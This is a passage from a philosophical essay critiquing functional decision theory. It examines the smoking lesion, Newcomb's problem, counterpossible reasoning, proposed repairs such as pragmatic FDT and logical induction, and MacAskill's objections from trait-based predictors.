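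But the objection does succeed in cases where the difference affects the decision itself. Suppose your brother reasons much as you do but cares a little more about fairness. He will often cooperate when you do, and sometimes when you don't. Testing him on many problems would show how often you agree, but not whether his choice in this particular one would follow yours. FDT has no rule for turning partial agreement into a probability.

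Bentham's Bulldog also describes a puzzle about exact copies. Someone is psychologically identical to you until the moment you both choose, and then she defects. Given that she defects, you do better by defecting too. But if you defect, you both do the same thing, so you are running the same algorithm and should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you do different things, so your algorithms differ and you should have defected.

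The puzzle arises only if what the two of you do in this problem helps to settle whether you are running the same algorithm. We can avoid this circularity by settling the question from how you were both built and how you would both respond to a range of other problems. An FDT agent then does not hold her defection fixed if she is running your algorithm, and you should defect if she is not. For Yudkowsky and Soares, however, a function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs. Two functions that differ on a single input are therefore different, so whether she computes yours depends partly on what you are about to do. To avoid the puzzle, they would need to say more about the process that produces the outputs, which would raise the questions about internal structure that they had avoided by defining functions so minimally.

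### Whether everyone needs such facts anyway

Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, concedes that the indeterminacy is a big challenge for FDT and makes two replies. The first is that other theories also depend on facts about computation. Many people think that whether an organism is suffering depends on the computations inside it, and they would have to give up this view if they denied that there are such facts. Demski thinks we also need these facts to reason about copies of ourselves, for instance when someone is unsure which of several identical people she is.

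This is a fair reply to someone who holds a computational view of the mind, which Chalmers was defending when he answered Putnam. But FDT and a theory of suffering don't depend on quite the same facts. For a theory of suffering, the question is whether a creature carries out *some* computation of the right kind. Two people can both be in pain although they would choose differently in almost every decision problem, so a complete theory of pain could leave open whether either of them computes the other's decision function. FDT requires a much finer comparison, and the near-copies show that this comparison is the difficult one.

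Demski's second reply is that the facts may be partly subjective. Standard decision theory already relies on the agent's own probabilities, and nothing outside her determines what those should be at the start. Perhaps she can also use her own judgements about what would change if her function returned something different. Demski grants that this extra freedom is still a drawback, and here it would be a serious one. An agent who judged that the lesion would change along with her decision would be right, by her own standards, to refrain, and she would have no reason under FDT to reconsider. The line between lesions and predictors would then be an opinion common among FDT agents rather than part of the theory.

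### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from July 2026, called pragmatic FDT, tries to do without any definition of when two algorithms are the same. Two processes count as equivalent if someone can actually construct the correspondence between them. The agent decides in four steps:

1. *Baseline.* She works out which act CDT recommends and how much utility it would bring.
2. *Search.* She looks for correspondences, probably real ones, between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
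3. *Evaluate.* For each correspondence she finds the best way to decide, assuming that her choice also sets the process at the other end. She gives this result a weight equal to her probability that the correspondence is real, and uses CDT's assumptions for the remaining probability.
4. *Adopt or default.* If the best result beats the baseline, the correspondence is "exploitable" and she acts on the best one she has found. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

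The correspondences are isomorphisms in a precise sense. Let f be the agent's function and g the other process's function, and let φ be a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs. The two are isomorphic if, for every input x,

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

In words, relabelling the input and then applying g gives the same result as applying f and then relabelling the output. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the output, so the two machines are isomorphic and it doesn't matter what the minus sign means. The relabelling can also treat many inputs as one, and it may cover only some inputs. For example, two negotiators from the same culture could correspond only in how they respond to a very low offer. This makes near-copies more likely to count as computing the same function than they are under the original formula.

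The agent uses ordinary methods to find correspondences. She can compare the source code of two processes, or give both a wide variety of inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. She can check a claimed predictor's record and run randomised trials to test whether he is relying on a gene that is only correlated with people's choices. She finds a correspondence to a predictor who simulates her but none to a lesion, so she takes one box and smokes.

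If a relabelling may cover only a few inputs, the definition of isomorphism excludes very little. Even the mapping from a diseased artery to "smoke" qualifies if we look only at people who face the standard problem, so we have to rely mostly on testing. The artery fails the test because it doesn't respond when we vary the agent's reasons. The proposal is helpful as an experimental version of Chalmers's requirement, since two people who disagree about an arrow can use it to investigate.

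### Whether "exploitable" is independent of the verdict

Before the agent acts on a correspondence, it must pass a third test. Besides being found and validated, it must be exploitable. The agent calculates exploitability from payoffs and probabilities, and someone with no opinion about Newcomb's problem could do the same calculation, so "exploitable" doesn't simply mean "gives the answer we wanted". But the calculation assumes that choosing her own output also sets the output at the other end of the correspondence. A two-boxer rejects that assumption, so the test cannot be an argument for it.

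Taken literally, the fourth step also goes wrong. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the predictor is simulating her, and already 99% sure that box B is full because she expects to take one box. The two figures she compares are:

One-boxing, with the correspondence: 0.9 × $990,000 + 0.1 × $990,000 = $990,000

Two-boxing, as the CDT baseline: $990,000 + $1,000 = $991,000

The baseline is higher, so she takes both boxes. If she expects this, she becomes confident that the box is empty, the baseline falls to $11,000, and by the rule she should go back to taking one box. Her mistake is applying the correspondence to one-boxing but not to the default act. If she applies it to both, two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $11,000 + 0.1 × $991,000 = $109,000, well below the value of one-boxing.

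With this correction, the proposal no longer needs exploitability. The agent compares expected utilities, and a correspondence that she can't profit from makes no difference to her choice. In the proposal's own example, a game against a copy in which CDT already recommends the best joint act, the correspondence is real but not exploitable. Whether two processes correspond is therefore a separate question from whether the agent can gain from it, and only the first bears on the line between lesions and predictors. Anderson and Piccinini draw a similar distinction. In the definition that Kersten reports, a system can compute without being usable by anyone, and usability only makes it a stronger case of computation.

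The correction also makes the agent's choice depend heavily on the search for correspondences. One-boxing now has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of a real correspondence is above about 0.1%, because box B can hold so much more money than box A. The smoking lesion has the same payoffs, so an agent who saw even a 0.2% chance of a correspondence between her reasoning and her artery would refrain from smoking. Restricting the search to probable correspondences prevents this, but it would also make her ignore a 30% chance that the predictor is simulating her, at great expected cost. It would be better to drop the restriction and rely on the evidence that arteries do not carry out anyone's reasoning, which is strong enough to put the probability of a correspondence far below 0.1%.

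### Agents with different abilities

Pragmatic FDT openly makes the right act depend on what the agent can discover. Two agents might face the same boxes and predictor, but only one has the skill to recognise that the predictor is simulating her. She takes one box while the other agent falls back on CDT and takes both, and under the proposal both decide correctly.

This is not an objection by itself, because what an agent should do depends on what she has reason to believe, in CDT as much as in FDT. A person who is cold but doesn't know that a switch controls the heating has no reason to press it, but that doesn't make the wiring relative to her abilities. If the less skilled agent is ignorant in this way, she has missed a fact about the predictor, and the line between lesions and predictors is as objective as the wiring.

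However, the proposal makes it hard to say what she has missed. In the third step she needs a probability that a correspondence is *real*, which makes sense only if there is a fact about whether it is. The proposal does not define sameness of algorithm, and its only criterion is that the correspondence can be built. If she must be able to build it herself, a simulation too complicated for her to analyse does not correspond to her reasoning at all, and the same predictor would be on one side of the line for her and on the other for a cleverer agent. If it is enough that somebody could build it in principle, the line no longer depends on her abilities, but we still need to know which mappings would count as success. The counterfactual requirement answers that for a lesion and for an exact simulation, but not for the brother who cares a little more about fairness.

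## What else changes when the function's output is supposed different

Even if the agent knows exactly which processes in the world compute her decision function, she cannot compare her options without knowing what else changes with its output. For at least one option, she has to suppose that the function returns something it does not return, and she needs to know what the rest of the world is like in that case. FDT's verdicts require the money in box B to change with the output while the condition of her artery stays the same.

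Knowing which processes compute a function settles only a small part of what else changes when we suppose its output is different. If two machines both add 6288 and 1048, and we suppose that the sum is 7337, then both display 7337. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that in FDT all implementations of a function have identical results "even counterfactually". But that doesn't settle whether 6289 + 1048 is now 7338, or whether bridges that engineers designed using arithmetic still stand. An FDT agent faces similar questions about functions that resemble hers and about whatever those functions influence. For FDT to separate predictor cases from lesion cases, some changes have to spread, but they must not reach the agent's artery in the lesion case.

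### The undefined operator

The "true" operator that Yudkowsky and Soares set aside in favour of a graph would have answered these questions. With it, the theory reads:

FDT*(P, x) = argmax over a in A of E( V | true( FDT(P̲, x̲) = a ) )

Their example of what true(φ) would supply is the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. An agent with this operator could apply it to "my function returns 'smoke'" and get the probability of cancer. Without it, whoever draws the graph has to decide whether cancer depends on the function's output.

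Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a variant, FDT′, that seems to avoid counterpossibles. An FDT′ agent asks what would happen if she used a different function, which is not impossible. She works out how well she would do with each function on a list and copies the choice of the best one. But the function she actually runs is the one that searches the list. It is not on the list itself, and it is the function the predictor modelled. If his model stays the same while she imagines running another function, so do the contents of box B, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. FDT′ recommends one-boxing only if she also imagines that everyone who predicted the searching function predicted it as though it behaved like the function on the list, which brings back the counterpossible.

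FDT′ has no such trouble with the smoking lesion. Imagining a different function doesn't change whether the agent has the arterial lesion, so the agent smokes. Holding the lesion fixed is easy, and CDT does it too, but it is hard to make the forecast vary without also making the lesion vary.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also has to answer only narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would differ if FDT returned something else, which takes much less than a general theory of counterpossibles. People already have some ability to notice when someone is predicting them.

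The comparison with mathematicians addresses only part of the problem. Until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the mid-1990s, mathematicians could ask what followed if it was false, because they didn't know that it was true. Someone who knows the proof can still ask what would be the case if the theorem were false, but she is supposing something her evidence rules out. An FDT agent is often in the same position as her, since the agent can work out that agents like her smoke.

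A reader's comment on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives a closer precedent. One way to test whether a large number is prime is to pick smaller numbers at random and use each to check whether the large number is composite. If it were composite, many of these checks would show it, so a long run of failures is strong evidence that it is prime. This reasoning uses the probability of those failures if the number were composite, even when the number is prime and could not have been otherwise. So some counterpossible reasoning is respectable. But here the probability comes from a general theorem about composite numbers, and nobody has a comparable theorem about decision functions that return "smoke". The nearest substitute would be statistics about the people who run those functions, and those people tend to have the lesion.

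Everyday judgement doesn't clearly favour FDT either. Suppose box B is empty. Schwarz says that if we ask what would happen if the agent took only that box, the natural answer in English is that she would get an empty box. He grants Terry Horgan's point that there is also a "backtracking" reading, on which we imagine the past differing to fit the choice, and she would get a million. But we can backtrack just as easily in the smoking case and say that if the smoker had refrained, she probably wouldn't have had the lesion. The ordinary reading holds both the forecast and the lesion fixed, and the backtracking reading varies both, but FDT needs the forecast to vary while the lesion stays fixed.

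### Contradictions, credences and other problems

Schwarz has three more specific worries about supposing that a function returns an output that it doesn't. One concerns proof by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives consequences until she reaches a contradiction. She accepts every step, including the contradiction, as something that would hold if there were a largest prime. But anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work this way, then box B would be empty if FDT recommended two boxes, but it would also contain a million and a round square. In the smoking case, an agent who in fact smokes would have to accept both that she would have the lesion if she refrained and that she wouldn't.

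One could consider only the closest impossible world, the one most like ours, instead of drawing every consequence. MacAskill doubts that this helps. When he tries to imagine the closest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines radically different laws of nature, because the actual laws rely on mathematics. Arteries might not exist under such laws.

Logicians do have systems in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* argues that modelling a counterpossible is therefore not the hard part. The hard part is that FDT doesn't say what depends on what, and the essay illustrates this with several ways for 6288 + 1048 to stop being 7336:

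- Arithmetic is otherwise unchanged. Subtracting equals from both sides then gives 0 ≠ 0, and no number is equal to itself.
- Addition makes an exception for this one pair of numbers.
- The plus sign stands for some other operation.
- The numeral 1048 names a different number.
- The two sides of the equation use different bases.

Supposing that FDT had recommended taking both boxes involves a similar choice. FDT could have been the same procedure with an exception for one input, a different procedure with the same name, or the same procedure under different laws of logic.

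Schwarz's next worry is that the supposition makes the agent's probabilities incoherent. She presumably still gives probability 1 to the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't calculate anything. But those axioms entail that the supposition is false. She is therefore certain of some claims but not of what they entail, which breaks a rule that every probability function obeys. This matters because FDT ranks acts by probability-weighted averages. It also bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximisation from more basic conditions on preference and belief, covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes that supposing something leaves the agent with coherent probabilities.

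Schwarz's remaining worry is that a claim about what FDT returns isn't limited to one time and place. Suppose FDT in fact gives one answer to problem P and another to problem P′. If the answer to P′ also changes when the agent supposes a different answer to P, he says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of acting differently in another.

FDT's verdict in the smoking problem depends on how far the supposed change in the function's output spreads. Suppose an agent faces the smoking problem today and Newcomb's problem next week. She might describe smoking as "taking the sure thousand" and suppose that a function which takes it today will also take it next week. In the formal model, with a 20% chance of the lesion, smoking gains her $200 on average, but a predictor who foresees two-boxing costs her $979,000, so on this supposition she should refrain.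 To get FDT's verdict, she has to suppose that the output changes in the smoking problem alone. But the change can't always be confined to a single input. Her twin's door is a different colour, so he has slightly different beliefs and gives the function a slightly different input, and FDT tells her to cooperate only if the change spreads to his case. The change therefore has to spread from her input to her twin's but not from the smoking problem to Newcomb's problem. That seems reasonable, because the twins go through the same considerations and the two problems call for different ones, but FDT's formula leaves this judgement to the person drawing the graph.

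### Credences about mathematics

Defenders of FDT can partly answer the worry about incoherent probabilities with logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which traders buy and sell claims and the prices serve as credences. The method sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. These credences behave in many ways like probabilities, but an agent can hold them without being certain of everything that follows from the axioms. She can therefore be sure of arithmetic and still give a real chance to each answer her function might return.

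With credences like these, she can work out how likely cancer is conditional on her function returning "smoke". Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that some functional decision theorists hope for a theory of this kind, but add that nobody has defined conditional probabilities for false logical sentences. Logical induction provides these probabilities only while the agent is still unsure of her output. Abram Demski, answering MacAskill on FDT's behalf, admits that logical induction has so far yielded only an evidential conditional, which behaves like FDT in some problems but not in general. An agent can use that conditional to work out what else to expect on learning her output, but FDT was supposed to need something different.

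Another approach uses proofs instead of credences. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, elliptic curves would have different properties, which makes sense because mathematicians have a proof that connects the two. Another comment on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* shows how a proof might connect an agent to her twin. She is in a red room and he is in a blue one, and their programs are written in languages that differ only in that capital and small letters are swapped. If her program cooperates, swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record of its computation gives another valid computation, so the program would also cooperate in a blue room. Translating it into his language doesn't change its behaviour, so he cooperates too. No comparable steps lead from "my program returns 'smoke'" to the claim that an artery is diseased.

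Modal updateless decision theory gives a precise model of this idea. "Updateless" means that the agent evaluates her options from the standpoint she had before making any observations, and "modal" refers to the logic of provability. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, she looks for a proof that some act leads to it, and she takes the first act for which she finds one. Searching in this order avoids the problem that anything follows from a false supposition, because once she finds a proof that begins "if I take this act", she takes the act and the supposition is true.

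If a perfect predictor computes the agent's function, the agent first looks for a proof that some act brings $1,001,000. There isn't one, because she would act on it by taking both boxes, and the predictor would have left box B empty. She then finds a proof that taking only box B brings $1,000,000, so she takes only that box.

Whether she smokes depends on how someone writes the problem down. In a simplified version, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. If the description includes, as a fixed fact, whether she has the lesion, then either way she can prove that smoking adds $1,000, and she smokes. But if it includes the premise that she has the lesion exactly when she smokes, she can prove that refraining brings $1,000,000, and she refrains. That premise might even be true of her. FDT's line appears in the model only after someone has decided that such a correlation does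 not belong among the premises.

### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility because some agents do choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that would matter.

This works well for a predictor who examined her this morning. If she had been the kind of agent who takes two boxes, he would have examined a different agent and would probably have left box B empty. We only have to suppose that she was already different before the examination.

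The lesion case is less straightforward, because someone who loves smoking could have been a refrainer in two ways. She could have loved smoking and refrained anyway, in which case she still has the lesion, or she could have had no love of smoking, in which case she probably doesn't. Supposing "I am the kind of agent who refrains" doesn't settle which, and the second may well be the smaller departure from the facts, since the first requires a person who reasons in an unusual way. To conclude that she should smoke, we have to add that her desires stay the same while her disposition changes. FDT's formula already includes this condition, because the variable's name specifies her utility function along with the rest of her probabilities.

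The contingent supposition also has trouble with the psychological twin. It concerns only her, and if she had been a different kind of agent, the man in the other room might still have been the same. We could imagine an early influence that changed them both, but one early enough to do that might also have given her a different artery.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* explores a related method, altering the past until it fits the imagined decision. In Newcomb's problem, changing the decision means changing the agent's past self, which in turn changes the predictor, even though the problem treats the predictor as part of the agent's surroundings. Likewise, a consistent history in which a woman refrains has to include some reason why she refrains, and the absence of a lesion is an obvious candidate.

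### Learning what one's function returns

Perhaps the agent could compare the utility she would expect if she *learned* that her algorithm was disposed to smoke with the utility she would expect if she learned that it was disposed to refrain, without supposing anything contrary to fact. Bentham's Bulldog considers this the obvious way to fill the gap in FDT and argues that it destroys the theory. People whose algorithms return "smoke" usually have the lesion, so learning that hers returns "smoke" would be bad news about her health, and she refrains. FDT then becomes an updateless version of EDT and gives the same answer in the smoking lesion that FDT's defenders criticize EDT for giving.

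Whether this follows depends on what exactly she learns. In the formal model, the lesion determines whether s, the output of the smoke-lover's function, or r, the output of the other one, controls her act. Suppose she learns that s is "smoke". This is a fact about what a certain calculation comes to, and it holds whether or not she is the one carrying it out. It tells her nothing about her artery, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.2. With r known to be "refrain", the figures are the familiar ones:

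Learning that s is "smoke": $794,200

Learning that s is "refrain": $794,000

She smokes, and she has used nothing but ordinary conditioning.

Now suppose she learns that the function she herself runs, whichever it is, returns "smoke". If she already expects s to be "smoke" and r to be "refrain", she can infer that she runs the smoke-lover's function and has the lesion. The figures become $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for refraining. Bentham's Bulldog has this case in mind, and the argument is correct for this kind of news.

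A defender of FDT can therefore insist on conditioning on the output of a fully specified function. That avoids the collapse in the formal model, where the agent has a complete account of how the lesion works, but it isn't a general solution. A real agent might know only that, among people with many different decision functions, the lesion is more common in those whose functions return "smoke". She might even have a full listing of her own function and not yet know what it returns. The output would then be evidence about which group she resembles, and a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of the lesion would be enough to make her refrain. If she understood her code well enough, she could judge from it whether the lesion had shaped it, and the output would add no further evidence. FDT would then recommend smoking for much the same reason that, according to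 the tickle defence, EDT does.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers a repair. When the agent conditions on her output, she could revise only her expectations about what other algorithms return and hold everything else fixed. A lesion is not an algorithm, so her belief about it doesn't change, and she smokes. The counterexample is a world where the lesion is harmless by itself, but an algorithm checks whether each person has it and, if so, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The repair lets her revise her expectations about that algorithm, so refraining would be evidence that it had found no lesion, and she refrains.

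This counterexample refutes the repair as stated but perhaps not a more careful version. The checking algorithm follows the same rule whatever the agent does, which is to harm those with the lesion and leave the others alone. Only its input, the state of an artery, differs between the two cases. If we hold inputs fixed and let only outputs vary, the checker makes no difference and she smokes. A predictor who runs her program on a description of the two boxes still makes a difference, because his input is her code, and the result of running it changes when we suppose that it returns something else. But holding the inputs fixed goes beyond conditioning, and conditioning gives us no reason to do it.

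### Later proposals

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use the explosion of consequences to FDT's advantage. If we suppose that FDT recommends something it doesn't, the supposed world is "contaminated" and everything is provable in it. In a clean world, some statements, such as 0 = 1, have no proof. So if we could identify the contaminated worlds and discard them, only the acts that FDT really recommends would be left. According to the essay, this probably won't work, partly because FDT has no axioms to test and partly because Gödel's results would limit what anyone could prove about such axioms.

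It also seems to get the order of explanation backwards. FDT is supposed to recommend an act after comparing what happens under each option, but here only one option is left to compare. Whether FDT recommends smoking or refraining, the world where it recommends the other is contaminated, so the method would be consistent with either verdict about the lesion.

Demski later moved towards the evidential answer that FDT was meant to avoid. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* begins by arguing that what an agent expects on supposing an act should equal what she expects conditional on it, because otherwise someone can offer her a set of bets that she will accept and is sure to lose money on. An FDT agent in the formal lesion model violates this if she knows how agents like her behave. She expects $794,200 on supposing that s is "smoke", but $11,000 conditional on smoking. On Demski's view, she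 can be right to smoke only if her act is no longer evidence of the lesion. The line between lesions and predictors would then depend on what her act is evidence of, and subjunctive dependence would not be needed to draw it.

A puzzle called Troll Bridge keeps Demski from simply adopting EDT. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the agent crosses when her system of logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and she gets −10. Suppose she could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. She would then cross only if her logic were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing is bad, crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, it follows that she can prove that crossing is bad, so she stays put although nothing is wrong with the bridge. Both Bayesian EDT and modal updateless decision theory fail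 in this way.

Demski proposes keeping the two expectations equal in real situations without calculating one from the other, so that they can differ inside a hypothetical argument like this one. Demski had not yet worked out a theory that does this. Such a theory would not help an agent whose smoking really is evidence of the lesion, since that is a real situation. A more permissive theory that Demski considers and rejects would let her smoke. It treats conditionals about one's acts as largely subjective, and mainly requires that if B is true, and A would be true if B were, then A is true. But that theory also lets a rational agent take two boxes, and its main requirement doesn't rule out her supposing that her lesion would vary with her choice.

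The post *Operationalizing FDT* examines what it means to set a logical variable in the graph by hand. Its main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and takes her to town only if the driver can tell that she will pay when they arrive. Once in town, the agent can conclude that she should pay only if she sets aside her knowledge that she has already been rescued, because the rescue depended on what her algorithm does at this point. So anyone defining the operation has to choose separately whether it cuts the arrows leading into the variable and whether it makes the agent forget facts that depend on the variable.

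The post leaves the smoking lesion unresolved and calls it "extremely confusing". But if someone draws an arrow from the lesion into the variable for what the agent's algorithm does, the four combinations give definite answers:

| Cuts arrows into the variable | Forgets facts that depend on it | Parfit's hitchhiker | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Doesn't pay | Smokes |
| Yes | Yes | Pays | Smokes |
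| No | No (this is EDT) | Doesn't pay | Refrains |
| No | Yes | Pays | Refrains |

The only combination that gives both of the answers FDT's defenders want is cutting the arrows and forgetting what depends on the variable. The post leaves open whether to use that combination or the one in the bottom row. But if the variable stands for a fully specified function, no arrow should run to it from the lesion, because an artery can't affect a calculation's result. The agent then smokes whether or not the operation cuts any arrows.

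The table assumes that we know which way the arrows point. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests finding out from patterns of independence among logical facts, much as statisticians use such patterns to infer causes. This requires probabilities that are not already 0 or 1, so an agent who knows the facts would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance. The post also offers a measure that works without pretended ignorance. Let L(A) be the length of the shortest proof of A. Two claims depend on each other if proving them together is shorter than proving them separately:

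L(A and B) < L(A) + L(B)

This measure classifies the simulating predictor and the lesion as FDT requires. A proof that the agent's function returns "one box" shares nearly all its steps with a proof that an exact simulation of it returns "one box". The condition of an artery is not a mathematical claim, so it has no proof that could share those steps. Applying the measure doesn't involve claims about what anyone ought to do or require the agent to suppose anything false.

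Appealing to shared steps does not yet replace the graph. Shared steps have no direction, so we can't tell from them whether the forecast depends on the function or the function on the forecast. The post's own procedure starts with an intuitive guess about the graph's arrows and then checks it. Sharing also comes in degrees. Any two agents who compare sums of money share some arithmetic, even if one is a predictor who has badly misunderstood the other. The account still needs a threshold for how much reasoning two agents must share before a change in one's output should change the other's.

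## Trait-based predictors and cases between a lesion and a predictor

Trait-based predictors forecast an agent's choice without simulating her or representing how she thinks, unlike the modelling predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. MacAskill gives three examples. One predictor knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and forecasts from the agent's nationality. Another knows how she has acted in the past. A third has painted the transparent box green, because green is the agent's favourite colour and she will struggle not to pick it up.

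Trait-based predictors don't have to be very accurate, since EDT and CDT recommend different choices whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. MacAskill argues that FDT, on its most natural reading, treats such forecasts as "mere statistical correlation" and recommends taking both boxes. Most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithm, so on that reading FDT would recommend two boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. Yet FDT's appeal began with the intuition that one should take one box.

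### How far the three examples are mere correlations

Past behaviour is the least convincing of the three. Suppose the predictor watched the agent face the same boxes last year with the same beliefs. Her decision function received the same input then as now, so it returned the same output. When an FDT agent supposes that this output is different, she also supposes that last year's choice was different. A forecast copied from that choice changes too, just as the scribe's note changes with the calculator's display. The connection is much weaker if the predictor only watched her play cards, because card games call on different reasoning.

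The green box is an odd case because the predictor partly causes the choice he forecasts. If the colour overrides the agent's deliberation, no decision theory can help her. If it only gives her one more thing to want, it changes an input to her decision function, as the lesion does by making people love smoking. But a predictor who has thought about what she likes, and how hard she will find it to resist, has already begun to model her in a crude way.

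The remaining trait, nationality, is a clear example of one that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning, but it is hard to build a Newcomb problem around it. Neal makes this point with a story that Viger, Hefer and Viger told against two-boxers. An oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, she takes both boxes, and box B is empty. But the contestant knows what Cassandra asked and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take two boxes. She can therefore work out that box B is empty before she chooses, and even an EDT agent would take both. Likewise, a Scot who knows exactly how the predictor treats Scots learns nothing about the box from her own choice.

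For EDT and CDT to disagree, the agent must be ignorant of something, such as which traits the predictor uses or how people with her traits tend to choose. Neal shows that a predictor could set up such a case with ordinary methods. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% would take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% would. A predictor who forecasts two boxes for everyone in the first category and one box for everyone in the second is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If he instead forecasts one box for a random 14% of the first category, he is right about 77% of each. To learn the percentages, he would first have to trick a sample of people into believing they faced a predictor with a proven record.

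Psychologists have come close to doing this. Neal recounts a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. There was no such program, but 65% of them took one box. A simple rule applied to their earlier answers would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people, so these figures are probably too high. Still, they make it plausible that a trait-based predictor's accuracy could be well above 50.05%.

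### Whether an FDT agent should take one box anyway

Abram Demski, commenting on a draft of MacAskill's essay, suggested that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in these cases. A Newcomb problem is *evidential* if the agent's act is evidence about what is in the box, and *functional* if the contents depend on her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares already recognise that the version with transparent boxes is functional but not evidential. It would be unsurprising if some problems were evidential but not functional.

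MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to rest on whether the predictor runs a simulation. This is a fair description of how people first react to the puzzle, since few ask how the predictor works before they choose. However, they may well assume that a predictor who is right 99% of the time is responding to them in particular, and they may change their minds on hearing that he only checked their passports.

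A simplified problem of Neal's supports this. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, and fills box B if most people in the population would take one box. The agent knows that the share of one-boxers is either 70% or 30%, thinks each equally likely and regards herself as typical. Her own choice is then evidence about the majority, so an EDT agent values one box at $700,000 and two boxes at $301,000. Two-boxers therefore expect to leave with less. But everyone finds the same thing in box B, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers whichever way the majority goes. When the predictor goes by passports, two-boxers likewise leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers of the same nationality, and one-boxers do better overall only because more of them are Scots.

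Neal nevertheless sees a dilemma for FDT. If an FDT agent takes two boxes when the predictor uses categories, the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection applies to her as much as to a CDT agent, since at 77% accuracy one-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000. She can answer that adopting another theory would not have changed her category, whereas it would have changed the forecast of a predictor that modelled her. This is a good answer, but a smoker can say the same about her lesion, and it means FDT's defenders cannot appeal to one-boxers' average winnings without first asking how the predictor works.

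The other side of Neal's dilemma is that an FDT agent might take one box even here. The predictor doesn't model her, but he relies on how earlier participants chose, and they had decision functions too. If she supposes that her own function returns "one box", perhaps she should suppose that some of them chose differently. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". Demski makes a similar suggestion. Perhaps a tenth of Scots reason about the boxes as the agent does, partly because they grew up reading a certain fairy tale. If we suppose that she takes one box, quite possibly they do too. Demski concedes that the connection is weak and that 10% may not be enough to change the forecast.

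But even a weak connection can justify one-boxing, because the possible gain is a thousand times the cost. Suppose the predictor fills box B for Scots if more than half of the Scots in his records took one box, and a tenth of those Scots share the agent's reasoning. Their choices change the forecast only if the other one-boxers make up between 40% and 50% of the records. Call the probability of this c. One-boxing gains an expected c × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is worth doing whenever c is above 0.1%. If the agent has no idea how the other Scots chose, and treats every share from 0% to 90% of the records as equally likely, c is about 11% and the expected value of one-boxing is about $110,000 higher than that of two-boxing.

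This is no more far-fetched than cooperating with a psychological twin, if the readers of the fairy tale reason as she does. It is hard to know whether they do, and growing up with the same story is poor evidence of it. Still, nationality is not automatically a mere correlation under FDT, because its status depends on whose choices made it a useful sign.

The same goes for genes. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a study that finds that most two-boxers have a certain gene and that one-boxers lack it. The predictor then reads the agent's DNA and fills box B if she doesn't have the gene. If the people in the study acted on impulse, her reasoning doesn't affect which gene the researchers identified. But if many of them had a gene that disposes people to reason as she does, the researchers labelled it a "two-boxing gene" only because that reasoning leads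 to two-boxing. If it led to one-boxing instead, the predictor would look for a different gene or fill the box for people who have this one.

The smoking lesion still doesn't count as dependent, although it also correlates with the choices of people who reason in certain ways. Other people's decisions help to explain what the gene-reader does with a gene, but they don't help to explain how the lesion causes cancer, because that process doesn't need a record of who smokes.

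### The discontinuity argument

In a further objection, MacAskill places the lesion and the predictor at two ends of a series. Let S be some physical process, such as a lesion, that tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in box B. If no predictor is involved, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that S instead affects the money through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make someone take one box, and fills her box. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one box in this case, and asks why it should matter so much that the influence of S passes through an agent.

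Many cases lie between these two. The agent who looks at S might understand only part of what he is doing, or none of it. According to MacAskill, there must be some level of sophistication at which the agent stops being a conduit for S and starts running the right sort of algorithm, and FDT's advice switches there. In another version of the argument, S itself becomes more complicated and more like an agent, in tiny steps, until it is a full predictor. Somewhere in this series, a minute change in the physical make-up of S switches FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

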